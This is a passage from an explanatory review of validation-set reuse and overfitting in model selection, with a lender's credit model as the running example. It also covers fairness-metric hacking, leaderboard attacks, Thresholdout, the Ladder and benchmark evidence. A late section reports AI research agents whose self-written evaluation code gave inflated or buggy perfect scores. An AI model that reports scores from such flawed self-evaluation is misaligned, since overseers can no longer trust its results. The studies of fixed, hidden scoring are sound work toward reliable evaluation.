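| Log loss as the metric | × 1.2 | × 0.5 |
| Small neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | × 5.0 | × 14.8 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.6 | × 0.6 |
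| 1,000 cases | × 0.8 | × 0.9 |
| 5,000 cases | × 0.5 | × 0.7 |

Log loss, one of the metrics in the table, penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. It depends on the exact predicted probabilities, whereas accuracy depends only on which side of a cut-off they fall.

More data and more thorough validation both reduced overtuning, as one would expect if noise is the cause. Longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, but the effect levelled off after roughly three-quarters of the 500 tries. Using AUC instead of accuracy doubled the odds, an unwelcome result for most lenders, though the episodes were somewhat milder.

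The large multipliers for boosted trees need careful interpretation. Relative overtuning is high whenever tuning had little to gain, so an algorithm that works well on its default settings can score badly on this measure while losing very little in absolute terms. The ranking of algorithms also varies between collections. In two of the others, boosted trees were fairly robust and neural networks overtuned more. The regressions also include no interactions, so they can't show whether a condition matters more for some algorithms than for others. A separate breakdown of the same experiment suggests that it does, since boosted trees overtuned heavily with a single split but much less with repeated cross-validation.

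The lender in the running example uses AUC and a single validation set, which both raise the risk, and it may well use boosted trees. Its validation set has 5,000 loans, whereas a single 80/20 split of the experiment's largest samples leaves 1,000 cases for scoring. But only 250 of the lender's 5,000 validation loans defaulted, so its AUC is still noisy.

### Choosing the model that looks fairest

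The same thing can happen with any statistic that a lender computes on a sample and then uses to choose a model. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) applies the argument to tests for discrimination. The title adapts "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A lender that searches many models for the smallest gap between groups may find one whose gap is small only in that sample.

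Their statistic is the gap between men's and women's *selection rates*, the share of each group for whom the model makes a positive prediction. They trained four types of model to keep this gap small, first on data from 2,754 mortgage applications in Boston and then on the 1,000 applicants in German Credit. They split each dataset at random ten times, with 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing, and trained every type of model afresh on each split. The table gives the average gap over all ten splits and the gap on the one split where logistic regression did best.

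| Model type | Boston, average | Boston, one split | German Credit, average | German Credit, one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% | 9.22% | 0.80% |
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% | 8.92% | 6.27% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% | 8.59% | 3.59% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% | 8.13% | 5.01% |

Logistic regression had the largest average gap of the four model types on both files, but each file also had a split where logistic regression had the smallest. A lender that used such a split, by chance or on purpose, could have presented the worst type of model as the fairest. Black and colleagues got a similar result with neural networks. On the Boston data, the network with the largest average gap, 10.78%, had the smallest gap on one split, 0.69%.

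Ten splits are enough to show that such a reversal is possible, but not how often it would mislead a lender, because Black and colleagues picked out the split that illustrates it. The splits also aren't independent samples, since any two of the training sets have on average 64% of the whole file in common.

The Boston result is stronger than the German one. Logistic regression's average gap in Boston is about twice that of the other models, while the four German averages lie within about one percentage point of each other. Each German test set has only 200 people. If 60 of them are women and the model's true selection rate is 70% for both groups, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points. If the gap is measured as an absolute value, it would then average between 5 and 6 points even though the true gap is zero. Much of the 8% to 9% in the table could therefore be noise, and so could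 the fall to 0.80%.

The 6.74% is also hard to interpret because each split produced a new model, so the logistic regression on that split may really have been fairer than the other nine. The experiment didn't check this by testing that same model on new applicants. It therefore shows that a single split is a poor basis for ranking types of model, but not how far the chosen model's gap would widen in use.

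Some lenders run searches of this kind. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending in the United States, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Most described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of candidates and keeping the fairest among those within 1–2% of the required performance. With so many candidates, the smallest measured gap is likely to understate that model's true gap.

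Some modellers also make little allowance for noise in the performance metric. One interview participant said that modellers often argued that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. In the running example, the difference in AUC between two candidates has a standard error of about 0.008, which is 8,000 times as large. One bank limits how many times its modellers can run an automatic bias check, but it does so for a legal reason. It worries that repeated runs would give them indirect access to data on race and ethnicity.

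### Can a measure of overfitting pick the model?

If validation scores can mislead, the lender might look for another sign of overfitting and prefer the candidates that show it least. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on neural networks for biology in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*. The logic of using a second signal is the same, although their problem differs from overtuning. The networks had to work on new kinds of molecules, proteins or drugs, and validation data from familiar kinds might rank them wrongly even without noise.

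They computed a number from the strength of each network's internal responses to its training data. In theory, a low value should go with a small *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. On the molecular tasks the number was correlated with the gap, at about 0.16 to 0.35. They then trained 48 networks at a time and checked whether they could use the number to pick the best one. This worked about as well as validation on the molecular tasks, where validation already worked, but didn't help where validation failed. On one protein task the validation ranking had almost no relation to the true ranking, and choosing by both signals gave a significantly worse network than choosing by validation alone.

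Part of the reason is simple arithmetic:

error on new data = error on training data + generalisation gap

A network can overfit less than another and still be the worse model. For example, a network with an error of 0.20 on its training data and 0.30 on new data has a gap of 0.10 between the two. A network with errors of 0.35 and 0.37 has a gap of only 0.02, but it is less accurate on new data.

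In the extreme case, a model does not overfit because it has learned nothing. On another protein task, Nagarsekar and colleagues examined the networks chosen using the new signal, which had seemed to beat validation in all 20 repetitions. In the typical network, 99.8% of the internal units had stopped responding, and the network gave nearly the same prediction for every protein. Its squared error was low only because the other candidates did worse than guessing the average. The equivalent for the lender would be a model that gives every applicant the same 5% risk of default. Its generalisation gap would be close to zero, and its AUC would be 0.5.

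## How badly can repeated feedback from one validation set mislead?

The winner's curse calculations assumed a fixed list of candidates. In practice, an analyst adds a variable, sees the validation score rise, keeps it and tries a related variable. This is *adaptive reuse*, in which the analyst scores many candidates on the same held-out data and each new candidate depends on earlier scores. In the worst case, adaptive reuse misleads far more than testing a fixed list of the same length.

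Most of the theory concerns accuracy, the share of cases that a model gets right, because accuracy is a simple average over cases.

### A list fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a random sample can stray from the true average. For one model, chosen without reference to the n validation cases,

Pr(measured accuracy is off by more than ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the *union bound*. For k models the right-hand side therefore becomes 2k exp(−2ε²n). Set this equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for ε:

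ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 5,000 cases, 1,000 models and 95% confidence, ln(2k/δ) is ln 40,000, or about 10.6, so ε is √(10.6/10,000), or about 0.033. All 1,000 measured accuracies, including the highest, are then within 3.3 percentage points of their true values. The margin is of order √(log k / n), so it grows slowly with the number of models, from 0.019 for one model to 0.042 for a million.

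A version of the inequality for averages over pairs applies to AUC, with the number of defaulters in place of n. With the lender's 250 defaulters, the margin is 0.146, which is too wide to be much use. Bounds like this usually overstate the error because they must hold for any data.

### When the analyst reacts to the scores

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the model does not depend on the validation cases. Building a model in response to earlier scores violates this condition, because a different 5,000 loans would have produced different scores and led the analyst to build a different model. A valid bound therefore has to cover every model the analyst might have built.

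Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, picture these possibilities as a tree. The root is the analyst's first model. Its accuracy on n cases can take n + 1 values, from 0 correct to n correct, and each value leads to the model that the analyst would try next. By the k-th round there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible models. The tree depends on the analyst's habits but not on which loans came up, so the fixed-list bound applies to the whole tree at once. With the size of the tree in place of k, the margin is roughly

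ε ≈ √(k ln(n + 1) / (2n))

For 5,000 cases, this bound is 0.09 after 10 rounds and 0.92 after 1,000, which is too loose to be useful. The bound now depends on the number of candidates itself, whereas before it depended only on the logarithm of that number.

Using a fresh validation set for every candidate would restore the old guarantee but require much more data. According to *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), testing T candidates this way takes T times as many cases as testing a fixed list of T models. For 1,000 candidates and a margin of 0.033, that means 5 million cases instead of 5,000.

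### A majority vote of random guesses

The tree gives only an upper limit, so the true damage might be much smaller. A simple trick shows that the damage can grow with √k.

Suppose an analyst has 5,000 validation cases, half labelled yes and half no. The analyst submits 1,000 models that answer every case by coin toss, and records each model's accuracy. If a model scores below 50%, the analyst reverses all its answers. The analyst then builds a final model that answers each case by majority vote of the 1,000.

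A coin-tossing model scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/5,000), or 0.0071. Its average distance from 50% is √(2/π) times that, or 0.0056. Reversing the predictions of every model that scores below 50% therefore raises the average score on the 5,000 cases to 50.56%. On any one of these cases, the expected number of correct votes is 505.6 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25), or 15.8. The majority is right if more than 500 votes are correct. That threshold is 5.6/15.8, or 0.36, standard deviations below the expected count, and a normal variable exceeds such a threshold about 64% of the time.

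So the final model has a validation accuracy of about 64%. On a new case, the model's 1,000 votes are still coin tosses, so its true accuracy is 50%.

While k is well below n, the same arithmetic gives a simple formula for the gap:

apparent accuracy − true accuracy ≈ (1/π) √(k/n)

| Random models submitted | Validation accuracy of the vote | Margin for a fixed list of that length |
|---|---|---|
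| 10 | 51.4% | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 54.5% | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 63.9% | 3.3 points |
| 5,000 | 78.8% | 3.5 points |

The vote exceeds the fixed-list margin after about 36 submissions. Nobody chose the 1,000 random models in response to a score, and nearly all of them score between 48% and 52%. Only the final vote depends on the scores, so that single adaptive step causes all of the overestimate.

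Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use a version of this trick to attack the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. Their version discards the low scorers instead of reversing them, and would score about 60% here. They tried it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking. The final entry scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but only about 50% on the other 8,000. The competition site Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to prevent this.

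Lenders don't submit coin tosses, but Hardt and Recht point out that the trick resembles *ensembling*, the common practice of combining several models into one. An analyst who builds hundreds of weak models, keeps those that did well on the validation set and averages them takes the same steps with models that contain some real signal.

### Selecting variables from pure noise

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, tested a routine that looks far more responsible. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 variables and a yes/no label. The variables and labels were all random and unrelated. Half the records formed a training set and the other half a *holdout*, which served as a validation set.

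The simulated analyst measured each variable's correlation with the label in both the training set and the holdout. The analyst kept a variable only if the two correlations had the same sign and were each at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then took the k remaining variables with the strongest training correlations, gave each an equal vote, and measured the combined classifier's accuracy on the holdout.

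With 500 variables, the holdout accuracy averaged over 63% across 100 runs, although the true accuracy was 50%. A noise variable has about a 5% chance of passing both checks, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass by luck. Each one's correlation on the holdout averages only about 0.015, but 500 such advantages add up, as they did in the majority vote. The training accuracy was also over 63%, so comparing it with the holdout accuracy would have wrongly reassured the analyst.

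The analyst mistakenly used the holdout twice, first to check the variables and then to evaluate the classifier built from them. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also use the same data for both purposes.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can only ask the algorithm questions about the holdout, such as "how accurate is this model?" Someone sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B before the first question. The algorithm then handles each question as follows.

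1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the answer on the training set and on the holdout, and compares the difference with T plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout answer with fresh noise added, and reduces the budget by one.

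Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and the noise in the comparison is negligible. If a model has a training accuracy of 0.80 and a holdout accuracy of 0.78, the analyst receives the reply 0.80. If its holdout accuracy is 0.70 instead, the reply is something like 0.706 and the analyst uses up one unit of budget.

The noise gives the algorithm a property called *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any one record in the holdout only slightly changes the probability of any set of replies. Researchers devised this property to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. Here it prevents the replies from revealing much about the peculiarities of the holdout records, so an analyst who sees only the replies cannot fit a model to those peculiarities.

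In the noise experiment, a variable's correlations on the two halves usually differed by less than 0.04, so Thresholdout mostly returned the training value and the analyst learned almost nothing from the holdout. The resulting classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout, and its reported accuracy was within 0.04 of its true accuracy. In a second experiment, Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the variables a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier through Thresholdout.

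Taken literally, the guarantee's conditions require nearly 7 million holdout cases to keep 1,000 answers within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one, and the lender has only 5,000. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose lower settings for their experiment than the proof requires.

Flexible models would also use up the budget quickly. Boosted trees often do much better on their training data than on new data, so almost every question about them would cross the threshold. The proof still holds if any other rough estimate replaces the training answer, and cross-validation within the training set would be a natural choice. AUC would also need much more noise to hide the influence of a single borrower, because one unusual defaulter among 250 can shift it by up to 0.004, while one case in 5,000 can shift accuracy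 by only 0.0002.

### Counting the bits

Dwork and colleagues also develop an argument that does not require adding noise. Suppose that everything the analyst learns from the validation set fits into b bits, meaning the answers to b yes/no questions. If the training data and the analyst's way of working are fixed, each of the 2^b possible combinations of answers leads to one final model, so there are at most 2^b possible final models. This list of models is fixed before anyone consults the validation set, even though nobody has written it down, so the fixed-list bound applies with k = 2^b.

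Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the result in general form. If M is the number of possible descriptions through which the validation set can influence the model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured and true error rates of every model in question differ by at most

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

This is the *description-length bound*. On 5,000 cases at 95% confidence, it gives a margin of 0.033 for 10 bits, 0.085 for 100 bits and 0.26 for 1,000 bits. Ten bits give the same margin as a fixed list of about 1,000 models, because 2^10 is 1,024. The majority vote used one bit from each of 1,000 submissions: whether the score was above or below half. Its gap of 0.14 is about half what the bound allows, so the bound is not wildly pessimistic here.

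The formula includes how much information the analyst could have received from the feedback, but not the size of the model. A neural network with a million parameters, fitted to the training set and then chosen with 10 bits of validation feedback, has the same margin as a small regression chosen that way. An exact accuracy on 5,000 cases has 5,001 possible values and can carry about 12 bits, so exact scores use up the allowance of bits quickly.

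### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep this count low. It relies on the observation that a competition needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far.

The organiser picks a step size, say 0.01. The Ladder computes each entry's error rate on the held-out cases. If the rate is more than 0.01 below the best published figure, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest 0.01 and publishes it as the new best. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. If the published best is 0.25, entries with error rates of 0.244 and 0.40 both get the reply 0.25, while an entry with 0.236 gets 0.24.

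An error rate between 0 and 1 can drop by a full step only about 100 times, however many entries there are. To write down the whole history of replies, one need only list the rounds in which the figure changed and its new values. This takes few bits, and the number of entries affects it only through its logarithm. Blum and Hardt show that, with a suitable step size, the published figure stays within an error of order

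(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the best entry's true error rate, whatever strategy the competitors follow.

The cube root makes this bound weaker than the one for a fixed list. Halving the error takes about eight times as many cases, rather than four. For 1,000 entries and 5,000 cases, the smallest margin the proof can guarantee is about 0.2, compared with 0.033 for a fixed list. The Ladder did much better than this guarantee in tests. Under the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels, its figure was off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest of k random guesses. Random entries rarely set a new record, so the attacker learns very little. On 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own scores, with a few neighbouring places swapped in the top ten.

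These tests used a version that sets its own step size and publishes a new figure only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as mainly heuristic, because the usual theory behind such a test fails once entries depend on earlier feedback.

The Ladder gives the analysts less information. Late in the lender's tuning, candidates may differ by 0.005 or less, and a Ladder with a step of 0.01 would give the same reply for all of them. The analysts could not tell a slightly better model from a much worse one, so they would have to rely on the training data to decide what to try next. The protection also weakens if people share results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one competitor holds several accounts, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the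 number of accounts. The same applies to five analysts who each have their own Ladder on the same loans and share their results.

### Only saying yes or no

A lender could go further and withhold the scores altogether. In the variant that Bertran and colleagues study, the only feedback is whether a model beat the best so far. With 5,000 cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. There are about 14 million ways to place six later improvements among 49 rounds, which is equivalent to about 24 bits. (In their experiments, automated research agents did about as well with this feedback as with full scores.)

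Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the idea to AI agents that repeatedly modify a system and test it on one benchmark. The agent learns only whether each change was accepted. Their method divides the permitted risk of error among all possible histories of acceptances and rejections, so each comparison must pass a stricter test as the number of possible histories grows. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) uses a similar tree of coarse results to decide whether to approve updates to an algorithm.

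In 200-round trials on a forest-cover dataset, up to 20.7% of the changes that rival methods accepted were not real improvements. Sun and colleagues' method accepted no such changes, and its final systems scored within 0.04 percentage points of the best rival's.

The stricter tests make small improvements harder to detect. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of 5,000 cases, and the lender tests one candidate per round at an overall error risk of 5%. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest reliably detectable improvement in accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points in the first round. By round 200, after the lender has accepted five candidates, it is about 4 percentage points. A lender hoping to accumulate many small improvements would therefore fail to detect most of them.

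### More than one notion of best

The Ladder reveals little because it tracks only one best score. With several criteria, a model can set a new best score under some weighting of them without being the best overall, and each new best score reveals more information.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, work out how many cases are needed when users may ask for the best score under any weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the number of cases still grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. But it rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Once there are on the order of log k criteria, the number of cases needed grows with √k, the same rate as for answering arbitrary adaptive questions. Since log k is small even for a long search, a modest number of criteria can remove most of the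 Ladder's advantage.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks that had five to ten criteria each. Each entry answered every question with one of two existing models, chosen at random, and a majority vote then combined the entries. In one version, the attacker saw an entry's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, it saw all the task scores for any entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task. The gap between scores on the reused data and on fresh data, measured at the 90th percentile of trials, averaged 4.1 percentage points with the overall score and 8.4 with the task scores. The attacker's entry came first on the reused data but not on the fresh data in 49% of trials with the overall score and 95% with the task scores.

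These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness. But a lender gives its analysts this richer kind of feedback when it shows them the AUC, the KS, the expected profit and the gap between groups for every promising candidate.

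## How much overfitting does repeated use cause in practice?

In the worst case, when a team keeps reusing one validation set, its scores can overstate performance by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of models tried. Researchers who re-examined heavily used benchmarks mostly found far less overfitting than this. Others, working with smaller validation sets or with AI agents that build the models, found scores several points too high and searches that stopped making progress. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in how noisy the scores were, who computed them and what information was available to the search.

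### New test images for old benchmarks

The most direct way to measure this overfitting is to score old models on newly collected data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had compared models for almost ten years. Most ImageNet papers developed and tested their models on the same images, so those images were in effect a validation set.

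The team repeated the original construction as closely as it could, drawing new pictures from the same sources and following the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, this meant using photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. The team collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then used them to score models from a decade of research.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find out whether overfitting was the cause, Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts:

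old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the part of the drop that comes from repeated use of the old images. The distribution gap is the part that arises if the new images are harder than the old ones. Sampling error comes from chance in which new images were drawn. With 10,000 images, it is at most about one point at 95% confidence, far too little to explain an 11-point drop.

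One model's drop can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but a comparison of many models can help. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. If adaptivity caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, and they lost the least. A straight line fits the results well on each benchmark, with accuracies in per cent:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

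ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Under the first formula, an increase in accuracy from 90% to 95% on the old CIFAR-10 images corresponds to an increase from about 79% to about 88% on the new ones. The models' ranking also barely changed. The most accurate model on the old ImageNet images came third on the new ones, but its accuracy matched the new leader's to one decimal place.

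Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

This is good evidence against a large adaptivity gap that grows over the years, but weaker evidence against a small one. Harder images alone could produce a slope above 1 if better models lose less accuracy on them, and that effect could hide a point or so of overfitting in the newest models.

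### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because nobody has to collect new data. The held-out cases are usually divided at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for all the cases without knowing which part each case is in. They see only their public scores while the competition runs, and the private scores decide the winner. The public part serves as a validation set and the private part as a test set. Since both normally come from the same population, the difference between the two scores reflects only overfitting and chance.

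*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of these, 34 used accuracy as the metric and 40 used AUC. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions (up to 35,247), public and private accuracy rose together and stayed close.

Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so the researchers also looked at the top 10%. In two of the four competitions, this group's public and private scores differed by about one percentage point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher. The average difference between public and private accuracy was within 2 percentage points in most of the accuracy competitions, and the differences were spread evenly around zero.

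Five competitions had larger gaps. The organisers of one confirmed that the public and private parts were not a simple random split. Another had about 4,000 test cases, all brain recordings from the same seven people. The other three had a public set of 90 cases and private sets of 209 and 100. Roelofs and colleagues do not count the five as adaptive overfitting, since the splits themselves could have produced the gaps. Excluding them makes sense when measuring the effect of repeated use, but a score from a small validation set is unreliable whether or not the set has been reused. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

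The researchers also ran a finer test and found signs of overfitting. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. In most of the four competitions, improbably large gaps were more common than chance predicts, and they were most common among the top 10% of submissions. However, with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The calculation also treats each submission as if it had its own random split, although they all shared one. Some overfitting probably occurred in these competitions, but it usually changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

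The evidence on AUC, the lender's metric, is less precise. The 40 AUC competitions look similar overall, with more scatter among the top submissions. Kaggle had published only total scores for them, so Roelofs and colleagues could not calculate error bars or tell whether the scatter came from overfitting or noise. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the site, also finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, with considerable variance in some competitions.

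Even without overfitting, the final ranking in a close competition can differ greatly from the public leaderboard. If hundreds of entries have nearly the same true accuracy, small random differences between the public and private cases are enough to reorder them. The entry that leads on the public cases may then finish far down the private ranking, although its accuracy has hardly changed.

### Models that make the same mistakes

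Why did so much reuse do so little damage? Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, point out that the models people compare tend to make the same mistakes. They took 66 ImageNet models and measured how often each pair agreed, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong about an image. If two models made their mistakes independently, then

expected agreement = (accuracy of A × accuracy of B) + (error rate of A × error rate of B)

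The 66 models were 75.6% accurate on average. If errors were independent, two models with that accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on about 63% of images. The expected figure across all pairs was 62%, but the actual figure was 85%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

One unlucky sample often gives many similar models misleading scores at once, so a new model adds less risk than the union bound assumes, since the bound counts each model's chance of a misleading score separately. For the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and a margin of one point, the union bound allows about 257,000 models. Mania and colleagues show that accounting for similarity raises this about fourfold. If we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that the models err independently on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million.

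Quadrupling the number of models would widen the margin by only about 4% under the usual calculation, because the margin depends on the logarithm of that number. Agreement between models has a larger effect on the winner's curse. At an accuracy of 75.6%, agreement of 85% means that the two models' errors have a correlation of about 0.6. By the earlier formula for shared errors, this multiplies the inflation of the winning score by √(1 − 0.6), or 0.63.

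Automated searches also produce similar models. In a search over neural network designs for CIFAR-10, 20 randomly selected configurations agreed on 97.5% of cases. Much of that agreement follows from their average accuracy of 96.8%, since models with independent errors would agree on about 94% of cases. The correlation between their errors is again near 0.6.

Similarity is therefore only part of the explanation, and the size of the ImageNet set probably matters more. With 50,000 images, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points. The best model Recht and colleagues tested was 26 points more accurate on the old images than AlexNet, an influential early network, and luck on the validation set could not explain a gain that large.

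### What happens with 500 validation cases

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn studied much smaller validation sets in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*. They ran automated searches on 64 datasets, 29 of which had a yes-or-no outcome. For datasets with more than 3,000 cases, they used 1,000 for training, 500 for validation and the rest for testing. For smaller datasets, they used a fifth of the cases for validation.

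Each search tried 250 configurations, each consisting of one of 17 kinds of classifier and its settings. Random search drew configurations without regard to earlier scores. Bayesian optimisation used earlier scores to choose each new one, so it was adaptive. The researchers repeated each search 100 times.

On the yes-or-no tasks, the configuration that the Bayesian search selected had a validation accuracy higher than its test accuracy by a mean of 3.3 percentage points and a median of 2.3. These gaps are much larger than typical gaps on Kaggle, even though the search involved far fewer tries.

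A gap like this could come entirely from picking the luckiest of 250 scores. To isolate the effect of adapting to earlier scores, Schröder and colleagues averaged the gap over every configuration proposed at a given step, without selecting the best. Random search should show no trend, because its proposals don't depend on earlier scores. In the Bayesian search, the gap tended to grow as the search went on, and the trend was statistically significant on 25 of the 29 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

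The study's main example is Adult, a dataset of about 49,000 cases. On this dataset, the last configurations the Bayesian search proposed had an average gap of about 0.8 points, and the winner had a gap of 2.2 points. So adaptation inflated the scores, but most of the winner's gap came from ordinary selection.

Larger validation sets helped random search more than Bayesian optimisation. On the Adult dataset, the winner's gap under Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times as large as under random search with 100 validation cases, and 3.3 times as large with 5,000. A validation set of several thousand cases therefore doesn't remove the effect of adaptation. Bayesian optimisation still found better models than random search, even though its scores were more inflated.

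Adaptive overfitting also seems to depend on the number of classes a model must choose between. It was significantly weaker on tasks with three or more classes, which agrees with earlier theory. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand, but loan default prediction has only two.

### AI agents that run the search

An AI research agent is a program built around a language model. It writes code to train a model, runs the code and revises it based on the score. *MLE-bench* tests such agents on past Kaggle competitions and awards them medals according to where their entries would have placed.

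Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, built an agent called AIRA-dojo for this benchmark and found that validation scores were a poor guide to its best work. They also found that its performance declined in long runs, which they attributed to overfitting. According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by an overlapping team, AIRA-dojo would have won medals in an additional 9 to 13% of runs if its final entries had been chosen by test score. This is an upper limit on the gain from better selection, because the entry with the highest test score owes some of its position to luck.

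Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that unreliable scoring was the cause instead. In the earlier experiments, the agents split the data themselves, wrote their own evaluation code and reported their own scores. A poor candidate could therefore get a high score from a lucky split or a programming error. Some bugs gave a candidate a perfect validation score regardless of the data, so no later candidate could beat it.

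To test this explanation, they took the evaluation out of the agents' hands. Before each search, they divided the labelled data once, at random, into three parts:

- The agents could see the 80% set aside for training and use it freely.
- A further 10% guided the search. The agents saw each candidate's score on these cases but not the labels.
- The last 10% had no role in the search. The system used it only at the end, to choose the final entry.

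Both 10% parts are validation sets in the sense used here, because the system uses them to choose among candidates. Kaggle's own test cases stayed separate. A program outside the agents' control computed every score the same way on the same cases.

The table gives the agent's average percentile rank across 30 competitions, roughly the percentage of human entries it would have beaten.

| Hours of search | Fixed, hidden evaluation | Self-reported scores | Difference |
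|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

These numbers come from the results table in *AIRA2*. The paper's text gives slightly smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, without explaining the discrepancy. Each percentile rank has a standard error of about 4 points, so the effect is large with either set of numbers. It is less clear whether performance with self-reported scores declined, because the text describes an early peak followed by a fall, while the table shows almost no change between 24 and 72 hours.

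A second comparison also supports noise as the explanation. If the agents had overfitted the 10% that guided the search, choosing the final entry by its score on those cases should have given worse and worse test results as the search went on, but test performance kept improving. Choosing by the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference. After 72 hours, the system was less than 4 percentile points below where it would have been if it had chosen by test score.

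Inconsistent scoring can weaken selection and inflate the winner's score. In the earlier example, the lender scored 100 candidates on the same 5,000 loans, and the winner was on average 0.008 better than the mean candidate. Suppose the lender instead scores each candidate on a different sample of 5,000 loans. The candidates' scores no longer share any sampling error, so the noise that affects their ranking rises from 0.0057 to 0.018. The winner is then only about 0.003 better than the mean candidate, and its score is about 0.044 too high instead of 0.011.

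Changing splits may not be the main cause, though. Schröder and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary tuning in which drawing a new validation split for every configuration improved the final model. The agents in the *MLE-bench* experiments also wrote their own evaluation code, and errors in that code may have done more harm than the splits. The experiment introduced fixed splits, hidden labels and outside scoring at once, so it can't separate their effects. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

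### Can a few words describe the winning strategy?

A model that scores well by fitting quirks of the validation set should be hard to describe briefly, because the description would have to include those quirks. Bertran and colleagues expressed this idea as a mathematical bound based on description length, and also tested the idea in experiments with AI agents on eight datasets. The tasks ranged from predicting income to generating images and modelling language, and most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 cases.

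In each experiment, an agent tried to improve a model for up to several hundred rounds, seeing only its validation scores. Whenever it set a new record, another agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). A fresh agent then had to build the model from this summary and the training data, without access to the validation set or the first agent's code. A summary this short has room for a type of model and a few settings, but not for much information about individual validation cases.

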